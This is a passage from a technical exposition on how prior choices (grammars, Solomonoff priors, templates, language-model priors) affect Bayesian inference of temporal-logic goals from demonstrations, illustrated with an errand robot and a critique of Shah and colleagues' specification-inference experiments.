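An efficient code can represent a formula with probability P in about −log₂ P bits. At 0.2 per node, each node adds 2.3 bits, so g1 takes 4.6 bits and g4 takes 18.6. The most probable goal is therefore the one that gives the shortest complete message, which contains a description of the goal and a description of the demonstrations given that goal.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use this form in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, where the goals are DFAs. They write each automaton as a string of bits that lists its number of memory states, its accepting states and the transitions that change its state. They use the string's length as the negative logarithm of the prior. Because the string omits transitions that leave the state unchanged, the prior favours automata that stay in the same state for most inputs, though a different encoding would favour different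 automata.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to work for any problem. It covers every process that a computer can simulate and gives each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the process's shortest program. The weights have a finite total because no program is the beginning of another. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, restate the prior's main guarantee, which is that if we use it to predict an endless sequence one symbol at a time, the total squared error is at most a constant multiple of K for the process that produces the sequence. However, no algorithm can compute K in general.

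K also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that the lengths of the shortest programs for the same output differ by at most c bits. A program in one language will run in the other if we put an interpreter in front of it, so c doesn't need to be larger than the length of an interpreter. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who found it independently. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as an example and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

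Demonstrations of a goal are rarely long enough to cancel the effect of the choice of language. Suppose c is only 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text. Changing the language could make one goal's description 100 bits shorter and another's 100 bits longer, which changes the ratio of their priors by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. Under the size principle, each morning on which the errand robot goes a, b, c favours g4 over g1 by a factor of 19, or 4.2 bits. The observer might need 47 such mornings to cancel the 200-bit change, and real interpreters are much longer than 12 characters.

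*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same point about prediction. For any short sequence and any continuation, one can choose a language that makes that continuation the expected one. Its remedy is to put existing knowledge before the sequence, so that the data are no longer short. An observer of errands could similarly include a record of earlier errands.

The theorem also applies only to prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, but that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff's prior, has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences for it.

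Even that constant bound does not hold for temporal logic, because one cannot write an interpreter in it. Suppose we drop F from the small grammar and add U and a symbol for "true". F c becomes true U c. Each F now adds a node, so goals that use F more often lose more probability. The size of g1 rises from 2 to 3, and that of g4 from 8 to 11. If the six rules are equally likely, g1 is now about 1.7 million times as probable as g4, up from 15,625 times.

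### Several spellings of one goal

The priors so far are for formulas, but an observer usually cares about goals. F a ∧ F c and F c ∧ F a are different formulas with the same meaning, and each has a prior of 0.00032.

For g3, we can put the three visits in six orders and group them in two ways, as (F a ∧ F b) ∧ F c or F a ∧ (F b ∧ F c). That gives 12 spellings, all with eight nodes. In g4 the Fs prevent regrouping, so we can only swap the two sides of each "and", which gives four spellings. Adding up the probabilities of the spellings changes the priors as follows.

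| Goal | Spellings of this size | Prior of one spelling | Prior of all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| g2 | 2 | 0.00032 | 0.00064 |
| g3 | 12 | 0.00000256 | 0.0000307 |
| g4 | 4 | 0.00000256 | 0.0000102 |

The formulas g3 and g4 are equally probable, but the goal "any order" is three times as probable as "this order", only because "and" lets us write it in more ways. This is reasonable if the grammar models how people put goals together, since a goal they can construct in more ways should be more probable. If the prior is only meant to favour simplicity, the number of ways to write a goal should not matter. The observer can then count only the shortest formula for each goal and divide each probability by the new total.

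There are also longer spellings, such as F F c and F c ∧ F c for g1. The probabilities of the infinitely many spellings of "visit the office" in this grammar sum to 0.054, and F c alone contributes about three quarters of that. A similar result, the coding theorem, holds for Solomonoff's prior. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, the combined weight of all programs with the same output is within a constant factor of the weight of the shortest one. Constant factors are unimportant in that theory, but a factor of three between g3 and g4 may matter to someone inferring a goal from one demonstration.

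Genitrini, Gittenberger and colleagues (2013), in *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions*, studied how the different ways of writing a function affect its probability in ordinary logic, without temporal operators. They took very large random formulas built from "and", "or" and n variables or their negations, with all formulas of the same size equally likely. Although this doesn't penalize length, the probability that a random formula expresses a particular function f is roughly proportional to 1/n^(L+1) when n is large, where L is the number of variables, counting repeats, in the shortest formula for f. Simple functions are more probable because more of the large formulas are equivalent to them.

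The researchers then treated formulas that differ only in the order or grouping of their terms as one formula. The preference for simple functions kept the same form, but its constants changed. For example, the probability that a formula is always true is about 3/(4n) when every spelling counts separately, but differs when some spellings are merged. They were surprised that ignoring order made a difference, because small cases had led them to expect none.

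Merging spellings more thoroughly takes more computation. Sorting the parts of every "and" into a standard order is quick and reduces the 12 spellings of g3 to one, but it doesn't merge F F c with F c, which means the same thing. Converting every formula to a minimal DFA finds all equivalences between LTLf formulas, but the automaton can be far larger than the formula.

A test that takes less computation is to run the candidates on some examples and merge those that give the same answers. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) does this when searching for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. It keeps the first program that produces a particular set of outputs and discards later ones that produce the same set. This works because any program that matches the examples counts as a solution. In goal inference, if the only examples were successful demonstrations,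 the test would wrongly merge g1 to g4, since they all give the answer "true" on a, b, c.

The observer therefore needs other traces to compare the formulas on. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, draw a random sample of inputs and treat two programs as equivalent if they agree on all of them. They then add up the prior probabilities of the programs in each group. They also bound the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, any program that agrees with the correct one on N sampled inputs disagrees with it on at most a fraction

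[ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)] / N

of all inputs, where P is the program's prior. For a formula with the prior of g4, 1,000 sampled traces and δ = 0.05, this is 1.6%. A larger sample gives a better guarantee, but it also splits the programs into smaller groups, each with less prior probability.

The choice of traces can decide which goal has the higher prior. The formula a ∧ F(b ∧ F c) means "start in the mail room, then visit the printer, then the office". It has seven nodes, and its four spellings have a combined prior of 0.0000512. The only three-step trace that satisfies it is a, b, c, so an observer who compares formulas on three-step traces will merge it with g4. The merged goal has a higher prior than g3. On longer traces the two formulas differ, because g4 lets the robot start anywhere. An observer who includes longer traces will therefore keep the formulas separate, and g3 will have a higher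 prior than g4.

### Templates

The small grammar gives most of its probability to goals that nobody would have, such as a ∧ b, which requires the robot to be in two places at once. One way to avoid this is to allow only forms that people are known to use. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue of patterns that recur in software specifications. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) builds its prior by filling in a template made of three of these patterns.

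Drawing a goal from this prior starts with a biased coin toss for each condition that might have to hold throughout and for each subtask that might have to be completed. One of three procedures then generates a random ordering of the subtasks. The number of possible goals is finite, so making their probabilities sum to one is never a problem. The parts also have fixed places in the formula, so swapping or regrouping them does not create extra ways to write the same goal.

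The drawback is that the template cannot express some apparently small differences in meaning. It expresses "the printer before the office" as ¬c U b, which forbids any visit to the office before the first visit to the printer. But g4 allows an early visit to the office as long as the robot returns there at the end, so the trace c, a, b, c satisfies it. No combination of the three patterns has exactly this meaning, so g4 has a prior of zero. The observer would never notice the difference on three-step mornings, because the template's version and g4 allow the same single trace.

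Other tools let the user supply the template. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) names Texada as one of the first of these and describes a later one, ATLAS, that accepts more general constraints on a formula's structure. In Bayesian terms, a template on its own is a prior that is zero outside the chosen form and favors no goal within it.

### Rule probabilities from examples

An observer can estimate the rule probabilities by counting how often each rule is used in a collection of goals that people have written. Suppose the collection consists of g1 to g4. These four formulas have 23 nodes, of which nine are F, five are "and" and nine are propositions. The best-fitting probabilities are 9/23 ≈ 0.39 for F and 5/23 ≈ 0.22 for "and".

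*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* reports that grammars fitted in this way always terminate. For a grammar with one kind of part, this is because each node creates fewer than one new part on average. Here, 19 of the 23 nodes fill a part that another node created, and the other four are at the top of a formula, so the average is 19/23. The average is below one in any collection of finished formulas, because the top node of each formula doesn't fill a part.

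Counting gives a probability of zero to any rule that the collection does not contain. If the grammar also allowed G, no observer using these counts could infer a goal with "always" in it. The standard correction adds a small number, typically one, to every count. Adding one would give G a probability of 1/29, or about 3%.

The grammar gives g3 and g4 equal priors whatever probabilities its five rules have, because each formula contains three Fs, two "ands" and one of each proposition. So even if people nearly always cared about the order of their errands, better counts could not make the prior reflect that. The grammar would need separate rules for an "and" inside an F and an "and" at the top of the formula. Each such distinction adds probabilities to estimate, usually from few examples.

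The same limitation affects whole programs. Davidson and colleagues fitted a grammar to games people had invented, but games drawn from it had much lower fitness than those produced by their full search. Their fitness function scores the game as a whole, so it can penalise parts that do not belong together, but some of the games from the search were still incoherent. To turn fitness into a prior, one would also have to convert the fitness f(g) of each game g to a positive weight, such as exp f(g), and divide by the total over all programs. That total is finite only if fitness falls quickly enough as programs get longer.

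Barke and colleagues take their counts from a language model. They give it the examples for one task, ask it for many candidate programs and count the rules in its answers. These counts define a grammar for that task alone, and a search then tries programs in order of decreasing probability. The method solved 58% of 299 tasks involving grid puzzles, text and tables of numbers. The same search without the language model solved 40%. Without the search, the language models of the time solved 2%, and their programs were usually wrong but used the right operations.

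### Language models as priors

A language model can also serve as the prior directly. It assigns a probability to any string by multiplying the probabilities of the string's successive pieces, much as a grammar multiplies the probabilities of its rules, but each piece's probability depends on everything before it. A language model can therefore give g3 and g4 different priors, and those priors can reflect that letters usually go to the printer before the office.

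A language model's output is not always a valid formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) translates requirements from English into LTL with small language models. Without help, one model wrote valid LTL 96% of the time and another only 10%. One of the paper's remedies is to block, at each step, any continuation the grammar does not allow.

If the model also serves as the prior, blocking invalid continuations can distort that prior. Suppose half of a model's outputs start with F and 99% of those are invalid, while the other half start with a proposition and are all valid. About 1% of the valid outputs then start with F. If we block invalid continuations one step at a time, every output that starts with F ends up valid, and the share of valid outputs starting with F rises to 50%.

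Another approach measures simplicity by the length of an English description. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), each hypothesis has an English description and a Python implementation. The prior is higher for shorter descriptions, the likelihood comes from running the code, and a language model revises the hypotheses to fit the data better. Using English descriptions can change which goals count as simple. "Visit all three places" is shorter than "visit all three places in that order", although the formulas for g3 and g4 are the same size.

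*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains behaviour using programs that describe an agent's routine rather than its goal. A language model is given some of the agent's actions and writes many short Python programs that might have produced them. Each program predicts one action at every step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the others share ε, so occasional mistakes do not rule a program out. Bayes' rule then weights the programs, with a prior that favours short ones. The researchers justify this prior by appealing to Solomonoff.

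Once a language model's prompt includes the demonstrations, its probabilities already reflect them and are no longer a prior. Multiplying those probabilities by the likelihood would count the same evidence twice. To avoid this, Chan and Cotterell fix the prior as the model's distribution before any new evidence arrives. When they later ask for programs with the new evidence in the prompt, they weight each program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one. A program that the new evidence made 100 times as probable gets a weight of 1/100 before they check whether it fits.

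They tested the method on 1,114 Python functions, which the system had to identify by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Starting from ten examples, the largest of the six language models reached 42% accuracy with the method, compared with 30% when the model chose the inputs itself and decided when to stop. One of the six models did worse with the method.

The prior was badly calibrated. For all six models, the group of programs with the highest prior contained the right answer much less often than its probability implied. An overconfident prior can end an inference too early, because a wrong program that starts with most of the probability takes strong evidence to rule out. The six models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger models may be better calibrated. Chan and Cotterell also point out that the test functions may differ from the programs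 that people would consider plausible.

Li and Teng give a reason why rare goals may remain a problem even for good models. They consider a predictor whose average loss exceeds that of an ideal Bayesian predictor by at most η. Its extra prediction error is also of order η when averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, but it can be as large as η/w for a single task with prior probability w. For a goal as improbable as g4 in the small grammar, 1/w is about 390,000. A language model could therefore be an excellent prior for common errands but almost useless for an unusual one.

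## How the prior changes which goal is inferred

With a probability of 0.2 per node, the small grammar makes g1 ("visit the office") 15,625 times as probable as g4 ("visit all three, in that order") before the robot moves. Each morning that the robot goes a, b, c, the size principle multiplies the odds of g4 over g1 by 19. An observer who combines the two will infer g1 at first and switch to g4 after enough such mornings, and the prior determines how many that takes.

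### The same route every morning

After n such mornings, the odds of g4 against g1 are

P(g4 | D) / P(g1 | D) = 19ⁿ / 15,625.

Since 19³ is 6,859 and 19⁴ is 130,321, g4 overtakes g1 on the fourth morning. The table gives the posteriors, assuming the goal is one of the four candidates. The last column gives g4's posterior under equal priors.

| Mornings | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g4 with equal priors |
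|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 1.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 1.9% | 0.06% | 2.2% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 67.9% | 2.2% | 0.14% | 29.8% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 88.8% | 99.9% |

After one morning, an observer with equal priors is fairly confident of g4, while an observer with the grammar's prior is almost certain of g1, even though both saw the same route and used the same likelihood. Allowing for occasional failures would not make them agree, because the route achieves all four goals.

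A steeper penalty delays the change from g1 to g4. If each node divides the probability by 10 instead of 5, g1 starts a million times as probable as g4, and g4 needs five mornings to overtake it. Even with the smallest penalty that keeps the total weight finite, a factor of about 4.46 per node, g1 starts about 7,900 times as probable as g4, so three mornings are still not enough for g4 to overtake it.

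Some methods skip the prior and return the shortest formula that fits. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) does this for traces that sensor faults may have corrupted. Its method considers slightly altered versions of each trace and looks for a minimal formula consistent with at least one version of each. Choosing the shortest formula acts like an infinitely steep penalty on length. An observer who used this rule to choose among the errand robot's four candidates, and saw only successful mornings, would choose g1 however often the robot repeated its route.

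### Adding an operator for sequences

Now suppose the grammar has one more operator, "in sequence", which takes three parts. Seq(a, b, c) abbreviates F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), so the operator adds no new goals. A proposition still has probability 0.6 (0.2 for each of the three) and F still has 0.2, but "and" and "in sequence" now have 0.1 each.

The prior of g4 becomes 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.0008, about 300 times what it was. The prior of g1 is still 0.04, so g1 starts only 50 times as probable as g4. The posterior of g4 is 27% after one morning and 88% after two. The observer needs half as many mornings as before, although the robot, its route and the possible goals are unchanged.

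The posterior also depends on how many parts the operator takes. If it takes two instead of three, "a, then b, then c" needs it twice, and the posterior of g4 is 4% after one morning, 42% after two and 93% after three.

Whether a grammar should include such an operator depends on how common ordered errands are, which an observer can also learn from earlier tasks. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) compares three priors over programs built from the same operators. One is an ordinary probabilistic grammar, and the other two give higher probability to programs that reuse pieces the learner has already found. For an observer with a prior like either of these two, seeing a few ordered errands would have much the same effect as adding "in sequence" to the grammar by hand.

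### When the order varies

Suppose instead that g3 is the true goal, and the robot visits all three places each morning in any order. If the robot makes no mistakes, the first morning with a different order rules out g4. The main remaining alternative is then g1, and each morning multiplies the odds of g3 over g1 by only 19/6, or about 3.2.

Under the original grammar, g1 still leaves g3 behind after eight mornings, with a posterior of 51% to 33%, but g3 leads by 58% to 28% after nine. If the observer adds up the probabilities of the 12 equally long spellings of g3, g3 overtakes g1 after seven mornings. With equal priors, g3 reaches a posterior of 74% after just two mornings in different orders.

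Although g3 and g4 have the same prior, g3 takes more than twice as long to infer because it is less strict. The number of mornings needed is roughly the logarithm of the prior odds divided by the logarithm of the factor by which each morning changes those odds. If the prior were another 1,000 times less favourable, g4 would need two or three more mornings and g3 would need six more.

Chan and Cotterell proved a similar result for their interactive program learner. If each answer is guaranteed to provide some minimum amount of information, the number of questions the learner asks grows at most with the logarithm of one over the program's prior probability. Correcting a bad prior therefore takes few observations when they are informative, but many when most of them would have looked the same under the competing goals.

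### Ties that repetition cannot break

The same grammar also generates some strong competitors to the four candidates. One is the formula a on its own, which means "start in the mail room". It has one node, a prior of 0.2 and nine satisfying traces, so after the first morning it is about ten times as probable as g1.

The formula a ∧ F(b ∧ F c) is harder to rule out. It differs from g4 only in requiring the robot to start in the mail room. Over three steps, both formulas allow the same single trace, but a ∧ F(b ∧ F c) has one fewer node, so it is five times as probable as g4 under the prior. It is still five times as probable after a thousand three-step mornings, because each morning's trace is equally likely under both goals.

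Chan and Cotterell's learner constantly faces ties of this kind. Because it chooses the inputs itself, every program that matches the outputs has a likelihood of 1, and the size principle doesn't help. The learner stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the posterior. Chan and Cotterell proved that it returns the wrong group exactly when a group with a higher prior than the right one also matches every output.

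Only a different kind of observation can break such a tie. If the robot has a fourth step and goes b, a, b, c, it achieves g4 without starting in the mail room.

### Three priors over the order of subtasks

The rule probabilities for the errand robot are invented. Shah and colleagues tried different priors on demonstrations of several tasks, first in 2018 and then in longer versions of the study in 2021 and 2023. Their template has three kinds of clause:

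- "Always" clauses, such as G τ, where τ means that the demonstrator's wrists are clear of the centrepiece.
- "Eventually" clauses of the form π → F ω, where ω means that a subtask is complete and π says whether the situation calls for it. For example, a dessert spoon must reach its place if the menu includes dessert.
- "Before" clauses of the form π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), which forbid completing subtask 2 until subtask 1 is complete, provided that the situation calls for subtask 1.

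The template lists every ordered pair separately, so a fixed order for three subtasks produces three "before" clauses, including one for the first and last subtasks.

Each possible "always" or "eventually" clause enters the formula with probability 0.8. This prior does not favor short formulas, because adding one of these clauses makes a formula four times as probable if nothing else changes.

The three priors differ in how they generate the orderings. The single-order prior shuffles all the subtasks and requires the resulting order. The chain prior also shuffles them, but after each one it starts a new chain with probability 0.3, and it requires an order only within each chain. The forest prior adds subtasks one at a time to a set of trees, in which each subtask must come before everything below it. A new subtask joins an existing tree with probability proportional to the tree's size, or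 starts its own tree with probability proportional to the constant 5. If it joins a tree, the prior repeats the same choice among the branches below the top.

The settings that Shah and colleagues print imply the following.

| | Single-order prior | Chain prior | Forest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one particular order for four subtasks | 1 in 24 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 169,344 |
| Probability of no orderings among five subtasks | 0 | 0.8% | 21% |
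| Average number of ordered pairs among eight subtasks (out of 28) | 28 | 11.3 | 3.2 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the forest prior favours longer chains than the chain prior does. If 0.3 were the probability of continuing a chain, the chain prior would average 2.8 ordered pairs, slightly fewer than the forest prior. That would fit the claim better, but both the algorithm and the text give 0.3 as the probability of ending a chain.

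### A likelihood that counts clauses

Shah and colleagues wanted a likelihood that needs no model of the environment. The N clauses of a formula can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, and only one makes the whole formula true. They treat all the combinations as equally likely, so a demonstration that satisfies the formula gets a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ. Adding a clause to the formula therefore doubles the likelihood if the demonstration satisfies that clause too. A demonstration that violates the formula gets a small constant, ε. They note that this matches the maximum-entropy likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues if the demonstrator almost always succeeds and random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time.

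The approximation is reasonable for the errand robot. "Visit the office" has one clause, while the template's version of "all three, in that order" has six, three for the visits and three for the orderings. One morning of a, b, c therefore favours the ordered goal by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, compared with 19 under the size principle.

However, some of those six clauses are redundant. If the mail room comes before the printer and the printer comes before the office, then the mail room must come before the office. A clause stating this last ordering rules out no additional traces, but it still doubles the likelihood of each morning's trace.

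Shah and colleagues compared this with a fixed error rate, which ignores the number of clauses. Suppose there are nine possible "always" and "eventually" clauses, the task requires all nine, and the order is already known. With a fixed error rate, the complete formula keeps its prior probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%, however many successful demonstrations there are. With clause counting, five demonstrations raise the odds on each clause from 4:1 to 128:1, and the probability of the complete formula rises to 93%.

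### Sampling from the posterior

With eight subtasks, there are 394,353 possible sets of chains and 4,782,969 possible forests, and each can occur with any choice of the other clauses. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves at random from one formula to another and spends more time on probable ones. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Draw a formula from the prior.
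2. Propose another formula.
3. Move to the new formula if it has a higher posterior. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of its posterior to that of the current formula.
4. Repeat, and use the share of time spent on each formula as its estimated probability.

They took 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100. Runs took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

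The worked example in Shah and colleagues' 2023 version counts the prior twice, because it draws proposals from the prior and then also includes the prior in the acceptance ratio. Initial odds of 4 to 1 on a clause would therefore become 16 to 1. When proposals come from the prior, the ratio should contain only the likelihoods. This mistake may be only in the explanation, because the researchers left the sampling to an existing programming language, WebPPL.

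### Navigation with known goals

In the first set of tests, a simulated agent had to visit several points while avoiding threats. The researchers knew the correct formula, so they could score each inferred formula by its similarity to the correct one. Similarity is the number of clauses that appear in both formulas divided by the number that appear in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

In one scenario the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order. Clause counting worked better than the fixed error rate, which left the posterior spread over many uninformative formulas. The forest prior did better than the chain prior with few demonstrations. With more, the chain prior led to exactly the right formula, but the forest prior did not, even with 30 demonstrations.

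Thirty demonstrations should have been more than enough evidence under either prior. Leaving out one of the six orderings lowers a formula's likelihood by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, while the forest prior makes the complete order only about 2,400 times less probable than the chain prior does. The sampler is the more likely cause. If each proposal is drawn independently from the forest prior, as in the worked example, there is only about a 6% chance that 10,000 proposals will include the correct order. Under the chain prior, it would appear about 140 times. Proposals that change part of the current formula would do better, but the example shows how a prior can affect the answer by determining which formulas the observer considers.

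The choice of prior mattered less in the other two scenarios. When three of five points had a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the correct formula among the five most probable under both priors. When no order was required, ten were enough to rank it first, although the forest prior left more probability on formulas with unnecessary orderings.

A reviewer of Shah and colleagues' 2018 version objected that the experimental results came from only one run. Repeated runs would have helped separate the effects of the prior from random variation in the sampler.

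### Setting a dinner table

In a physical task, six people set a table 71 times, using up to eight pieces of tableware. The correct formula has 12 clauses, which require the demonstrator to avoid the centrepiece, put each required piece in its place, and put down the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

With the chain prior, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With the forest prior, the inferred formulas had extra orderings. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula required the fork to come before the spoon, although four of the demonstrations broke this rule.

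Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, point out that if a teacher always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, the order may be a coincidence or a social convention, and an ideal learner would keep both possibilities in mind. An order that people follow in 67 of 71 demonstrations is unlikely to be chance, but it could easily be a habit, such as working from left to right.

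Shah and colleagues attribute the extra orderings to the forest prior, but the settings printed in their paper do not support this. Adding "fork before spoon" to the correct formula multiplies its prior probability by 0.39 under the chain prior and by 0.1 under the forest prior, so the forest prior penalizes the extra clause more.

Either factor is also tiny compared with the evidence from 71 demonstrations. The researchers chose ε so that one violation would cancel four successes, which can mean two things. If a violation cancels four doublings of the odds on the extra clause, the clause gains 67 doublings and loses 16, so it should appear under both priors. If it cancels four demonstrations' worth of support for the whole formula, the clause should appear under neither. The different results probably came from the sampler or from settings that differ from the printed ones.

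The similarity score makes the mistake look small. A formula with all 12 correct clauses and one extra ordering scores 12/13, or 92%. A formula that leaves out only the rule about the centrepiece also scores 92% (11/12), although a robot that followed it might knock the centrepiece over.

### Judging air exercises

The last test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had achieved three objectives: winning air superiority, destroying a target in a set period, and losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. Nobody had written a correct formula, so the researchers tested whether inferred formulas could predict the commander's judgements.

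Some exercises had failed, so they also needed a likelihood for failures. Of the 2ᴺ true-false combinations of a formula's N clauses, all but one violate the formula, so a failure that violates it gets a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1). This ratio is 1.33 for two clauses and 1.03 for five. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a formula that it satisfies, but it barely distinguishes between formulas that it violates.

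The researchers trained each method on 18 exercises and tested it on the other six, rotating until every exercise had served as a test. They compared the formulas with two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a transformer. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Each score is an average over the two outcomes, "achieved" and "failed", and a perfect score is 1.

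| Method | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, chain prior | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Formulas, forest prior | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| LSTM | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The transformer did better than the formulas on two objectives and worse on the third. The choice of prior mattered for only one objective, and with 24 exercises, a gap of 0.05 is about one exercise.

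The formulas had a clearer advantage when the training data contained only successes. The transformer then labelled every test exercise a success, while the formulas inferred with the chain prior rejected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures for the three objectives. However, the formulas' F1 score for air superiority was lower than the transformer's (0.44 against 0.50).

Shah and colleagues also inferred a formula for each objective from all 24 exercises, with F1 scores of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.96. These scores measure how well the formulas fit the data that produced them, so they are weak evidence of how well the formulas would fit new exercises. The formula for limiting losses also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and release its weapons, neither of which the objective called for. The formula for destroying the target required shooting down every enemy aircraft,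 which the researchers thought unnecessary.

### How incidental clauses get in

The researchers explain that the unneeded loss-limiting clauses often held when the objective was achieved. Both the prior and the likelihood favor including such clauses. An inclusion probability of 0.8 gives an "always" or "eventually" clause odds of 4 to 1 before any data. Every successful demonstration that satisfies the clause doubles those odds, so ten demonstrations raise them to 4,096 to 1. A conditional clause's odds rise even when its condition is false. For example, a table set for a meal without dessert counts as evidence that dessert spoons matter.

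Changing the prior delays the problem only slightly. With an inclusion probability of 0.2, the odds start at 1 to 4, and four more demonstrations offset that.

The larger fault is doubling the odds after each success, which is right only if a demonstrator who did not care about the clause would satisfy it half the time. If such a demonstrator would satisfy it 90% of the time, each success should multiply the odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Twenty successes should then raise odds of 4 to 1 to about 33 to 1, but doubling raises them to over four million to one. With a factor of 1/0.9, a low inclusion probability would matter, because 20 successes would raise odds of 1 to 4 only to about 2 to 1.

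Shah and colleagues reply that extra orderings "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors". This is partly right, because any way of setting the table that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the correct one. A robot that manages to follow the stricter formula will therefore set the table properly.

A robot that infers an extra requirement may not always be able to satisfy it. If the robot must place the fork before the spoon and the forks are still in the dishwasher, it will wait or give up when it could have carried on with the spoons. An extra requirement can also conflict with a new instruction that is compatible with the real goal.

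The reply is weakest when the formula is used to judge other people's behaviour, which is one of the applications the researchers propose. The formula with "fork before spoon" would reject four of the 71 demonstrations, all of which were acceptable. Shah and colleagues suggest that the forest prior scored lower in the air exercises because its longer chains rejected successful missions. The formula for limiting losses would also wrongly fail a mission that lost no aircraft but shot down too few of the enemy's.

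### Checking how much depends on the prior

An observer can find out how far an inference depends on the prior by repeating it with other reasonable priors:

1. Before using any demonstrations, draw goals from the prior and look at them. Counting the orderings would have revealed that the forest prior, as printed, produces fewer than the chain prior.
2. Rerun the inference with a second grammar that can express the same goals but makes different ones short.
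3. Rerun it with a second penalty for size, or a second inclusion probability.
4. For each question of practical interest, such as whether the order matters, add up the posteriors of all the goals that give the same answer.
5. Report the answers that hold in every run. For the others, report the range and look for a demonstration that would settle the question.

If the posterior comes from a sampler, each run also needs to be repeated with the same prior. Otherwise the observer may mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the prior.

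The table shows the posterior of g4 for the errand robot under four priors. The third row uses the grammar that has "until" but no "eventually", so each F φ becomes true U φ.

| Prior | After one morning | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grammar, 0.2 per node | 0.1% | 30% | 99% |
| Original grammar, 0.1 per node | 0.002% | 0.7% | 71% |
| "Until" instead of "eventually" | 0.001% | 0.4% | 59% |
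| "In sequence" added | 27% | 99% | over 99.9% |

After three mornings, the observer can report that the robot has to visit the office, because all four candidates require it. The observer can't yet tell whether the robot has to visit the places in order, because the probability ranges from 0.4% to 99% depending on the prior. After five mornings, every prior makes a fixed order more likely than not, but whether its probability reaches 95% still depends on the grammar.

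Another reviewer of Shah and colleagues' 2018 version asked why they had not combined their three priors, giving each a probability of one third. Mixing is a safe default, because a half-and-half mixture gives every goal at least half the prior that either component gives it. Mixing the original grammar equally with the one that has "in sequence" gives g4 a posterior of 16% after one morning and 78% after two. But the mixture gives only one number per goal, so an observer who sees the 16% cannot tell that one grammar gave 27% and the other 0.1%. Running each grammar separately shows this disagreement, so those results are worth reporting even if the final answer comes from the mixture.

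## Searching for probable formulas

So far, the errand robot's observer has compared goals from a given list. An observer who has only a grammar must also find the goals worth comparing. The small grammar, with only F and "and", allows 6,792 formulas of up to eight nodes. Adding G, X and "or" raises this to 437,592, and this larger grammar allows about two trillion formulas of exactly 16 nodes.

### No slope to follow

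An observer who fits a reward function with numerical weights can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the fit, then adjust the weights to improve it. Formulas have no such gradient, because no series of small changes turns F c into G c.

Small edits to a formula can also have very different effects on which traces succeed. In F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), changing the last F to X doesn't change which three-step traces succeed. Changing it to G means that no trace can succeed, because the robot would have to be at the printer and in the office at once. Putting "not" in front of any formula swaps its successes and failures.

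Scoring a candidate can also be slow. Checking whether a trace satisfies a formula is quick, but an observer who uses the causal-entropy model needs a new planner for every candidate.

### Finding the smallest formula is NP-hard

Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* that finding the smallest LTL formula that accepts some traces and rejects others is NP-complete for several small sets of operators, including F with "and". No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

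An example shows the idea behind their proof for F with "and". A robot succeeds by visiting rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. It then fails three times, first skipping rooms 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. The formula F(room 2 ∧ F room 3) accepts the success and rejects all three failures, because the robot skipped room 2 or room 3 each time it failed. Finding the shortest such formula means finding the smallest set of rooms that includes at least one room skipped in each failure. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

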